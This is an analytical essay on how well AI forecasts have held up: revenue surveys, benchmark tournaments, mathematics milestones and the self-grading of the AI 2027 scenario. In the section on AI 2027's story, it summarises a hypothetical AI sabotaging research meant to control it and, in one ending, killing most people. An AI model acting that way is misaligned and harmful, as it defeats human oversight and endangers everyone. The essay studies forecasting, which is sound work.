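| Annualized revenue of the largest AI company (AI 2027) | September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | End of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |
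| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | End of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Large effects on GDP and employment | By late 2026 | Not expected | Not seen |

The forecast of $16 billion was too low partly because the survey gave people an outdated starting figure. It put the companies' annualized revenue at $4.7 billion, using an August 2024 number for OpenAI, but the total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting figure. That is still far too low, because revenue actually grew about 4.8-fold. Even so, the forecasters did much better than a forecast of no change.

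The forecasters did worse on public concern than a prediction of no change would have. About 0.4% of Americans had named computers or technology as the country's most important problem in 2024, and repeating that figure would have been much closer to the outcome than the forecast of 2%. Some of those who gave the highest forecasts had expected job losses and safety fears to alarm people. Epoch AI suspects that many others just picked a small round number.

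Revenue forecasts can also be too high. Todd predicted that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026, and he now thinks he may have overestimated. Forecasters were right not to expect large effects on GDP and employment, but this took little skill, because assuming no change gave the same answer.

### Do the revenue figures contradict the history?

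In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI, like electricity and computers, will change society only as fast as organizations can adapt. They also class electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean minor. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think human and organizational change will limit the pace more than those abilities do.

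Their example is medicine. AI may find promising drugs much faster, but clinical trials will still take years, so patients won't get the drugs much sooner unless someone also speeds up testing. They criticize both people who ignore such bottlenecks and people who treat them as permanent. They think the slow trial system should be reformed, perhaps by testing more drugs in computer simulations. Their position is less of a forecast of slow change than it may sound, because people can change the institutions that set the pace.

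Others see the revenue figures as a sign that AI is spreading faster than this history suggests. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AI models become more impressive at the rate people with short timelines predict, but more useful at the slower rate people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI finds that the survey largely supports this, except possibly on revenue. Revenue was nearly double the respondents' median forecast, even though they were more bullish about AI than almost anyone, and companies rarely keep increasing their spending at that rate on something they find useless.

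AI might well spread faster than the electric motor did. A factory owner had to buy motors and eventually put up a new building, while most office workers can use AI on a computer they already have. AI can also do some of the reorganizing, such as rewriting old software or drafting new procedures. About three years after the release of ChatGPT, AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks. Motors didn't supply 5% of factory power until about 1900, nearly two decades after Edison's first power stations. The two percentages measure different things, so the comparison is rough.

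But revenue measures what customers buy, which can differ from what they gain. Between 1899 and 1904 the share of factory power from electric motors roughly doubled, but productivity did not surge until 15 years later. A company that pays for AI while it works out how to use it is in the early part of the J-curve, where spending rises before measured output does. Rapid sales and the lack of an effect on GDP are therefore compatible with both views. In a post on AI forecasts, Hanania asks where the growth and the job losses are, given that those who predicted rapid improvement in AI have been right.

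AI's effects are not yet obvious in national statistics partly because AI, like computers in 1987, is still too small a part of the economy. If AI helps with 5.7% of all work and cuts the time that work takes by a quarter, it saves about 1.4% of working time. Spread over three years, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which economists would struggle to distinguish from normal fluctuations in productivity. AI revenue of $100 billion is only about a third of 1% of American GDP, and some of it comes from customers abroad.

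That explanation could fail within a few years. If the revenue of the three companies kept growing 4.8-fold a year from its level at the end of 2025, it would pass $3 trillion by the end of 2028, or roughly a tenth of American GDP. Sales on that scale would be very hard to reconcile with an economy that looked unchanged. If growth slows sharply before then, slow reorganization could be the reason, but so could shortages of computing power or falling prices. In their main theses, Kapoor and colleagues don't say how fast institutions change, so a slowdown would be consistent with their view but wouldn't confirm it.

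## Forecasting tournaments on AI benchmarks and mathematics, 2019 to 2026

A test score or a proof can settle a forecast on the day it appears, whereas economists may argue for years about whether AI has raised productivity. Since 2019, several organizations have collected forecasts of AI test scores and proofs, with stated probabilities and rules for resolution, which most older predictions lacked. The forecasters usually expected benchmark scores to rise more slowly than they did, and almost all of them underestimated how fast AI would advance in mathematics.

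### The first tournaments

In 2019 Open Philanthropy commissioned a tournament on AI progress from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts into one. The 111 questions covered benchmark scores, computing power, numbers of research papers, and economic indicators such as the stock-market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of them had a clear answer. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found no overall bias towards fast or slow progress across these 69, but forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated computing power and paper counts.

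Prieto is wary of concluding from these results that AI does well on tests and disappoints everywhere else, because some of the other questions had little to do with AI. For example, some concerned the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference dates than on progress.

The combined forecasts were only slightly better than chance. On the score Metaculus used, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over all possible answers gets zero. The tournament forecasts averaged 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of the same type on the site. They were about as accurate two years ahead as they were less than one year ahead. Forecasts that were too high were often far too high. If the forecast ranges had been well judged, the result would have fallen below the forecast's 10th percentile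 in only a fifth of the overestimates, but it did so in more than half.

A 2021 contest produced larger errors in the other direction. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor, had superforecasters on the platform Hypermind predict scores on two benchmarks. MATH consists of competition problems for strong high-school students, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions from many academic and professional subjects. Ajeya Cotra and Kelsey Piper describe the results on the blog Planned Obsolescence. The best model had scored about 7% on MATH at the start of 2021. The superforecasters expected about 13% by June 2022 and considered anything above 20% extremely unlikely, but the best score was 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best score was 68%.

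Steinhardt's own forecast for MATH had been even lower. He apparently corrected for that one bad miss a year later, when he forecast both scores for July 2023. The results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of his ranges, close to the middle.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and subject experts to answer 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether accurate short-range forecasters held particular views about human extinction. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had resolved. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

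| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| **Average** | **24.6%** | **9.7%** |

After the Olympiad question alone, a reader who had trusted the two groups equally should trust the experts almost four times as much as the other group, since 8.6 is 3.7 times 2.3. Multiplying the ratios for all four questions would give a factor of about 65 if the results were independent. But all four resulted from the same improvement in language models, so the true factor is probably much closer to four than to 65.

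Across all 38 questions, the experts were only about as accurate as the superforecasters. One reason is that the experts also expected more progress in climate technology, where this made them less accurate. In 2024, hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. Machines captured 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts may therefore have done better on AI because they were optimistic about technology in general, rather than because they understood AI.

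Individual forecasters in both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but did not beat either of two mechanical rules, "nothing changes" and "the trend continues". The questions favored these rules, since many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median forecast was much more accurate than a typical participant's, by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat "nothing changes" but not "the trend continues".

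Short-range accuracy also had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, so knowing who did best on the 38 questions doesn't help in deciding whether to believe a high or a low estimate of extinction risk. This is a weak test, however, because only some of the questions were about AI and all resolved within three years.

One forecast for 2030 already looks far too low. According to a post on Planned Obsolescence, the experts and superforecasters both expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost roughly $100 million to $180 million. A reader of the post pointed out that the experts' estimates had been much higher before they discussed them with the superforecasters. Similarly, in RAND's 1964 survey, the experts' second answers about machines and IQ tests were closer together but less accurate than their first.

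### The AI Digest survey for 2025

The website AI Digest surveyed 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. Most had some experience in AI, usually five years or less, and half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. They underestimated AI companies' revenue for the end of 2025. They also forecast the best score on each of five benchmarks, and the results below are from Epoch AI.

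| Benchmark | Starting score given | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; 1 is an expert's reference solution) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software) | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking-competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

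A forecast of no change would have been much worse on four of the five benchmarks. On SWE-bench, it would have been only slightly worse if it had started from the later score of 71.7%. Two of the medians were almost exactly right, but the one for FrontierMath was accurate partly because of when the survey ran. Late in 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that this was already above the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement.

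Some of the other errors probably came from wrong starting scores. AI Digest told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, unaware that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. Adding that to 45% would have given a forecast of 72% and halved the error. On SWE-bench, several respondents started from a score that was too high. They reasoned from the 71.7% that o3 achieved with five attempts at each task, but the survey's rules allowed only one. This probably helps explain why the result fell short of the forecast, which Epoch AI finds slightly puzzling.

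Epoch AI gives two further reasons for the miss on Cybench. Some respondents stressed how hard the tasks were instead of extending the trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid publishing high scores because high scores would suggest that their models were dangerous.

The respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for hacking, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for helping to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised the first two ratings. In April 2025 it changed its rating system, and Binksmith and colleagues wrote the next month that they would not be able to resolve the question about weapons. The organizers later resolved it as "yes". Without that question, these median forecasts have a Brier score of 0.14, which is good. Including it raises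 the score to 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% every time.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected them later. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, three of its staff, who are known for expecting very fast progress, ranked 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413. On the questions where they did worst compared with others, they had expected too much progress. Two forecasters can also agree about next year's scores and disagree by decades about human-level AI if one of them thinks benchmarks are a poor guide to real work, and a year of benchmark results can't settle that disagreement.

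### The LEAP panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, repeatedly surveys leading computer scientists, economists, company staff and policy researchers, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its first three surveys of 339 experts. The median expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and the median member of the public 50%. Fewer than a quarter of the experts expected 90% or more. The score had reached 94% by September 2026, according to Todd.

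A forecast about difficult programming problems failed even sooner. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The miss is a little less dramatic than it sounds, because the test had only 15 problems. A reader of the report noted that the four best earlier models had solved one problem each, covering three different problems in total, so GPT-5.2's five added only two to the number AI had already solved.

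In spring 2026 the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task that AI completes four times out of five. When the survey opened on 20 April, the best model's time horizon was 1.5 hours. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That result exceeded the public's year-end forecast and nearly reached the other two.

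### Mathematics

The largest errors were about mathematics. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven unsolved problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. People had solved only one by 2025. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in 2023 expected AI to need 27 years to solve a problem of this kind and 22 years to prove theorems that the best journals would publish. In the December 2024 survey, according to Todd, the date for a problem of Millennium rank was about 2054, about four years later than in the 2023 survey, although the same researchers' date for high-level machine intelligence had moved five years earlier.

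On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had worked on it for 88 hours. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude, the company's model. Members of the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

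A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of an early success. Most of the forecasters did not give a probability for 2026, but we can estimate one by assuming they thought the event equally likely each year until it happened. The table does this for four forecasts. The market is *In what year will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?*, where a few dozen people traded.

| Forecasters | Asked in | Forecast for a Millennium-type problem | Implied chance by September 2026 |
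|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | Autumn 2023 | 50% by about 2050 | 7% |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | 50% by about 2054 | 4% |
| LEAP experts | Mid-2025 | 60% by 2040 | 6–7% |
| A small prediction market | July 2025 | 55% by the end of 2029 | 19% |

The small market did best, though one event can't show that its traders knew more than the experts. LEAP's question was also easier to satisfy, because it counted a problem that AI had only "substantially" helped to solve. A quarter of LEAP's experts gave the event more than an 81% chance by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than 30%.

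A question's wording can also delay its resolution by years. In mid-2026, the median forecast for Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) was December 2035, from only 17 forecasters. The question requires an AI system to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof, so OpenAI's solution will not count until a journal publishes it. Even then there may be a dispute, because the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster believes that OpenAI used a method from his unpublished work, which the company denies. The Riemann proof probably won't count, since Alpöge guided Claude towards it.

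Mathematicians were little better at predicting when the hardest problems would be solved. In October 2026 the leading mathematician Terence Tao suggested that people and AI might together prove the Riemann hypothesis by 2050. They did so the following month (Hindustan Times, *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI*). Tao's earlier forecast about open problems in general was much closer. In Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, published in December 2025, he expected AI to sweep through thousands of unproven conjectures "in the next few years" and solve a few high-profile ones. Ten months later OpenAI announced that its agents had solved at least 372 open problems.

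Those 372 came from about 4,000 problems that OpenAI had given its agents, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so the agents solved roughly one in eleven. OpenAI has not said which problems they failed to solve, which makes it hard to forecast what AI will solve next, even for people who now expect rapid progress.

Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving a Millennium problem by December 2027. He explains that he expected a larger gap between answering difficult questions with known answers, as on FrontierMath, and having new ideas. Hubert Dreyfus had made a similar distinction in 1965, when he argued that success on tidy problems is weak evidence of success on untidy ones. Expecting such a gap in mathematics was reasonable until 2026, but even an unsolved mathematical problem is tidy in one respect, because a computer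 can check a proof.

### Company leaders and yearly predictions

In October 2026 Todd compared different groups' forecasts with AI progress over the previous 18 months. He concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Researchers had done better but had still underestimated it, and only the heads of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic. He suggests adjusting the company heads' forecasts, because what they said would happen in six months took six to 18.

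The first part of this ranking fits the 2022 tournament, but it fits the LEAP panel less well. In spring 2026 the superforecasters' median forecast for METR's time horizon was slightly higher than the experts'. The superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Perhaps the superforecasters had learned from their earlier misses, as Steinhardt did.

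Todd's correction for company leaders works for some forecasts. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AI to be writing 90% of code within three to six months. By Amodei's account, this was true at Anthropic and some other companies that autumn, but it was not true of programming in general. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies.

Some other forecasts missed by more, and some are too vague to score. Late in 2024, Elon Musk predicted that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. When that date came, Claude Opus 4.5 still failed a fifth of software tasks that take a person about half an hour. Fortune (2025) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has described the world as "on the cusp" of artificial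 general intelligence, a description that includes no date.

The correction also fails outside the period and subject it came from. Even tripling the time Musk allowed for a million robotaxis gives a deadline of April 2022, when Tesla had none in service. For longer forecasts, the correction gives too wide a range of dates to be useful. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Multiplying the time he allowed by one to three gives a date between 2026 and 2034.

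The annual *State of AI Report* has a longer record than any of these executives. Since 2018 each edition has ended with about ten predictions for the following year, which the next edition grades. Of the 69 graded predictions, 33 came true, 13 partly came true and 23 failed. A forecaster who always predicted that the event would not fully happen would have been right 36 times, slightly more often than the report, but would have missed all 33 events that did. Because neither gives probabilities, counting successes can't show whose predictions were more useful.

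The *State of AI Report* grades its own predictions and advises readers to be suspicious of those it counts as partial successes. With half credit for these, its predictions through the 2024 edition scored 75% on what companies would do, 63% on research, and 38% each on investment and geopolitics. It attributes most of its failures to timing. For example, it predicted in 2023 that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. This happened later than predicted but well before 2030, the year for which participants in the 2022 tournament had expected less than a fifth of that sum.

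### Why the forecasts were too slow

One of the two main reasons Todd gives for his errors also applies to other forecasters. AI began to improve faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure that the faster pace would last. Many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one, but progress stayed on the new one.

The LEAP forecasts of METR's time horizon show how much the choice of trend matters. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, the long-run pace of one doubling every seven months gives 3.4 hours at the end of December, which was the median expert forecast. Doubling every four months gives 6.4 hours. Todd had forecast 6 hours, and in October that seemed on track. Forecasters who extend a trend therefore have to decide how many years of data to use. A longer series is usually safer because it is less noisy, but it responds slowly when the pace really changes.

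The second error comes from the shape of benchmark scores, which usually follow an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%. This happens because tasks differ in difficulty. A weak model solves only the few easiest tasks, a steadily improving one soon reaches the many of medium difficulty, and at the end only a few very hard ones are left. In a simple description of this pattern, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) grow by a constant factor in each period. The table shows scores on an invented benchmark where the odds triple every six months, alongside the forecasts of someone who sees the first gain of about four points and expects the same gain every six months.

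| Months | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 24 | 30 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual score | 2% | 6% | 16% | 36% | 62% | 83% | 94% |
| Forecast after 6 months | 2% | 6% | 10% | 13% | 17% | 21% | 25% |

The model improves at the same rate throughout, but the forecast is 69 points too low after three years. Todd made a version of this mistake in August 2025, when he forecast a score of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026. AI passed that score a year early. He had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

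Forecasters who know about the curve can still be wrong. Some respondents to the AI Digest survey argued that scores rise quickly in the middle of the curve, so they forecast about 90% on SWE-bench. The score stopped at 81%. A forecaster also has to guess where the curve will flatten, which depends on how many tasks are flawed or unusually hard.

Superforecasters probably had another reason to underestimate the pace of AI progress. They had earned their reputations mostly on geopolitical questions, such as whether a government will fall within the year, where usually nothing changes. Expecting little change made their forecasts more accurate on most of the 38 questions in the 2022 tournament, but less accurate on the ones about AI.

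Forecasts that use benchmarks to predict how AI will perform at real work can also overestimate progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's time horizon with OpenAI's data on how its staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI could complete with 80% success grew much more slowly than the extrapolations implied. Real tasks are messier than benchmark tasks and often have no automatic check. A forecaster who had raised every forecast after the surprises in mathematics would have been less accurate here.

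## The AI 2027 scenario and its grades

Tournament forecasters answer one question at a time, while a scenario forecast is a dated story of how events may unfold, with figures readers can check later. The best-known scenario of AI progress is *AI 2027*, which a small research group called the AI Futures Project published on 3 April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI the year before. The group has graded its own predictions twice, and both times found AI was progressing somewhat more slowly than in the story.

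### The story and its dates

The scenario follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, which focuses on building AI that can speed up AI research. The first agents, in mid-2025, can order a burrito or add up a month's expenses, but they make mistakes and few people use them. Eli Lifland, another author, describes what happens next in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*. By early 2026, progress on AI software is 1.5 times as fast as human researchers could make it alone. In early 2027, AI almost fully automates coding, and China steals OpenBrain's best model. Over the rest of the year, each AI helps to build a better one. OpenBrain goes from automated coding to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task, in about twelve months. *AI 2027* calls this the takeoff.

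The story then splits in two. OpenBrain's staff see signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, the company races on, robots build more robots in 2028, and in 2030 the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company switches to a safer design, which works. Lifland says the scenario has two endings partly because a single one might have made its writers look more confident than they were.

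Many of the details are unlikely even if the general picture is right. For example, Lifland thinks the authors gave the AI's exact goals in the story a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. If a story had ten independent details, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance that all ten would is about 11%. Grading each prediction separately is therefore fairer than asking whether the whole story happened.

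### Why the authors expected it later

When the team began writing AI 2027 in 2024, Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff was roughly 2027. By publication, it had moved to 2028, and other team members had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. Scott Alexander, who helped with the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that the team kept 2027 because Kokotajlo still considered it the most likely single year, and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland likewise says that moving the takeoff to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

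The most likely year can come before the median date because a technology can be decades late but only a few years early. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 5% chance of happening before 2027, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 12% in 2029 and 48% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

Alexander suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which leaves about a 20% chance of progress at least that fast. If 2027 ends without superintelligence, the authors will have been much less wrong than the title implies. The low probability also makes the main forecast hard to refute, so the smaller predictions for 2025 and 2026 are a better test.

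### Kokotajlo's earlier scenario

Readers took AI 2027 seriously partly because Kokotajlo had written a blog post in 2021, *What 2026 Looks Like*, that described the next five years of AI. Alexander calls it a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. The forecast was impressive because few people outside the field had talked to a language model in 2021, and ChatGPT was more than a year away.

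Alexander lists three errors. Kokotajlo expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen. So the one capability he misdated arrived earlier than he predicted, and he overestimated an effect on society, which is also the kind of prediction on which Isaac Asimov and the other science-fiction writers did worst. Alexander was working with Kokotajlo when he wrote this and didn't count the predictions, so his praise can't be compared with the science-fiction writers' scores.

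### How the authors grade themselves

The authors write down a detailed path, later compare it with events, and then speed up or slow down the rest of the path to match. For each measurable prediction, they divide actual progress by predicted progress. A result of 1 means that progress is on schedule, and 0.5 means that it is half as fast as predicted.

Progress was slowest on SWE-bench Verified, which tests repairs to real software. In the scenario, the best score rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score reached only 74.5%, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). That was a gain of 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted 13. Respondents to the AI Digest survey also expected too high a score on this test.

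OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, and growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than the leading company reached it in the scenario. In February 2026 the authors estimated that overall progress was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

They judged most of the story's descriptions to be on schedule too. AI agents were impressive but unreliable, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had raised their ratings of how much their models could help someone make biological weapons. But they conceded that one passage, about how companies train models to follow written rules, was already true at publication. They had also expected the leading company to be three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but put the actual lead at two months at most.

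### The error in the graph

AI 2027's time-horizon forecast has two grades because its published graph contained a mistake. The graph was supposed to show how METR's 80% time horizon would grow if AI progressed as fast as in the story, but the curve rose faster than the forecast's own calculations implied. The real time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the correct curve and 0.66 times the pace of the published one.

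The first number is the better measure of whether the authors' reasoning was sound, while the second is the fairer score for what they told the public, since readers could only see the graph. The authors say that if they had used a newer version of their model in April 2025, their grade would have been between the two.

### The speed-up of AI research

AI 2027's lowest self-assigned grade, 17%, was for how much AI speeds up AI research, the prediction that matters most to its story. The blogger behind Second Thoughts pointed this out and argued that the overall grade of 65% mainly reflected things like benchmark scores and data center construction.

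Kokotajlo replied that the 17% was misleading. He and his co-authors had come to think that AI was helping researchers less in April 2025 than they had assumed when they wrote the story, so their starting figure was too high. Suppose a forecaster believes that AI already makes research 20% faster and predicts that it will make research 40% faster in a year. The true figures are 5% at the start and 25% a year later. The gain is 20 points, as predicted, but a grader who counts from the forecaster's original 20% finds a gain of only 5 points and gives a grade of 25%.

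Kokotajlo's explanation is reasonable, though it replaces one error with another. AI 2027 was roughly right about the rate of improvement but wrong about how useful AI was at the time, which its authors could in principle have checked.

They could not have checked it easily, because the measurements disagree so much. In a randomized trial by METR, open-source programmers took longer on their tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025. A later METR study found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, but METR thought the true figure was higher, because programmers who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them 4 times as fast. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, so Kokotajlo settled on a factor of 2.

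### How the choice of metrics changes the grade

The 65% depends on how the authors averaged their predictions. Seven of the 15 were about computing power. When the authors gave each prediction equal weight, the average was 75% and the median 84%. When they grouped the predictions by subject and gave each subject equal weight, they got 58% to 66%. They sensibly preferred the second method, although it gave them a lower grade, because they consider computing power less informative than what AI can do with it.

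In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the estimate from 65% to between 70% and 90%, but it had also changed which metrics it counted. It dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench, where the result had been poor, and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. It also split the speed-up of research into one figure for public models and another for companies' internal ones. Some of the rise may therefore come from the new metrics rather than from faster progress.

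The lowest grade in August was for public concern about AI, because the survey the authors had chosen showed no increase. They thought AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they had picked the wrong survey. They also admitted a clear miss about China. In the story, the Chinese government brings its AI companies together in mid-2026 and makes computing power a priority, but they had seen no sign of this. They had predicted that the best Chinese models would be about six months behind, which was close to the seven months they measured.

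An earlier outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more generous. It found that every prediction for August 2025 had essentially come true by the end of September, which put actual progress about one month behind the scenario. Covering five months of the scenario in six months is a pace of 83%, within the range that the authors reached a year later.

### From a pace to a date

AI 2027 places the takeoff between January and December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, 21 months becomes about 32 (21 ÷ 0.65) and 32 months becomes about 49, so the takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The table repeats the calculation for other grades the authors have given.

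| Pace | Takeoff begins | Takeoff ends |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | April 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | May 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2028 |
| 84% | May 2027 | June 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | March 2028 |

The choice of metrics changes the start of the takeoff by about a year, while answers in the AI Impacts surveys differed by decades. The one-year range is narrow only because every row is based on the assumption that the scenario is right about everything except its speed.

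The calculation also assumes a constant pace. The authors expect growth in computing power and research staff to slow, so they adjusted the February estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

A deeper assumption is that progress before the takeoff is evidence of whether a takeoff will happen. A reader of Second Thoughts objected that AI 2027 is two stories, one in which AI improves steadily until early 2027 and one in which it suddenly takes over most office work. The first could come true without the second, so good grades for 2025 and 2026 do little to show that a takeoff will follow. Lifland expects plenty of evidence before the takeoff, though people will have to interpret it carefully. The speed-up of AI research, the measure with the worst grade, is the best candidate for such evidence because the scenario's takeoff depends directly on it.

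### How the forecasts moved

The AI Futures Project invited a rival forecast before publication. A team of five from the forecasting company FutureSearch studied the project's calculations and estimated when a "superhuman coder" would exist, meaning AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The team's median estimate was 2032. It expected research bottlenecks, commercial distractions and government intervention to cause delays.

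FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) traces how the forecasts changed over the next year. The dates in the table are medians for a superhuman coder or a similar milestone. (The April 2025 date for Kokotajlo is for the takeoff.)

| Forecaster | April 2025 | January 2026 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2028 | Late 2029 | About mid-2028 |
| Lifland | 2030 | Early 2032 | About mid-2030 |
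| FutureSearch | 2032 | 2032 | 2031 |

During 2025 the authors moved their forecasts later, towards FutureSearch's. Kokotajlo cited better models of AI progress and slightly slower progress than he had expected. In April 2026 both men moved their forecasts about a year and a half earlier. METR's time horizon was doubling every four months, rather than the five and a half they had assumed, and the latest coding agents had impressed them.

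FutureSearch moved only one year, mainly because events had started to resemble the story. In the story, an AI becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code. Anthropic gave the same explanation for the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which found thousands of serious security flaws. Some of FutureSearch's other parallels are looser. In the story, people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions in 2027, and FutureSearch compares this with the Pentagon's decision in February 2026 to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which a judge later blocked. A reader could find many matches this loose in any detailed story, and FutureSearch concedes that stories are hard to evaluate for accuracy.

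The largest change came in November 2026. METR had spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), Anthropic's scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the recent acceleration to AI.

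Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario. Under their grading method, covering 24 months of the scenario in 19 months is a pace of about 126%. A closely related measure had been graded at 17% in February. They now think that AI able to replace a company's human researchers, a harder milestone than a superhuman coder, will probably arrive in 2027. Lifland's earlier median forecast for its arrival was about 2030.

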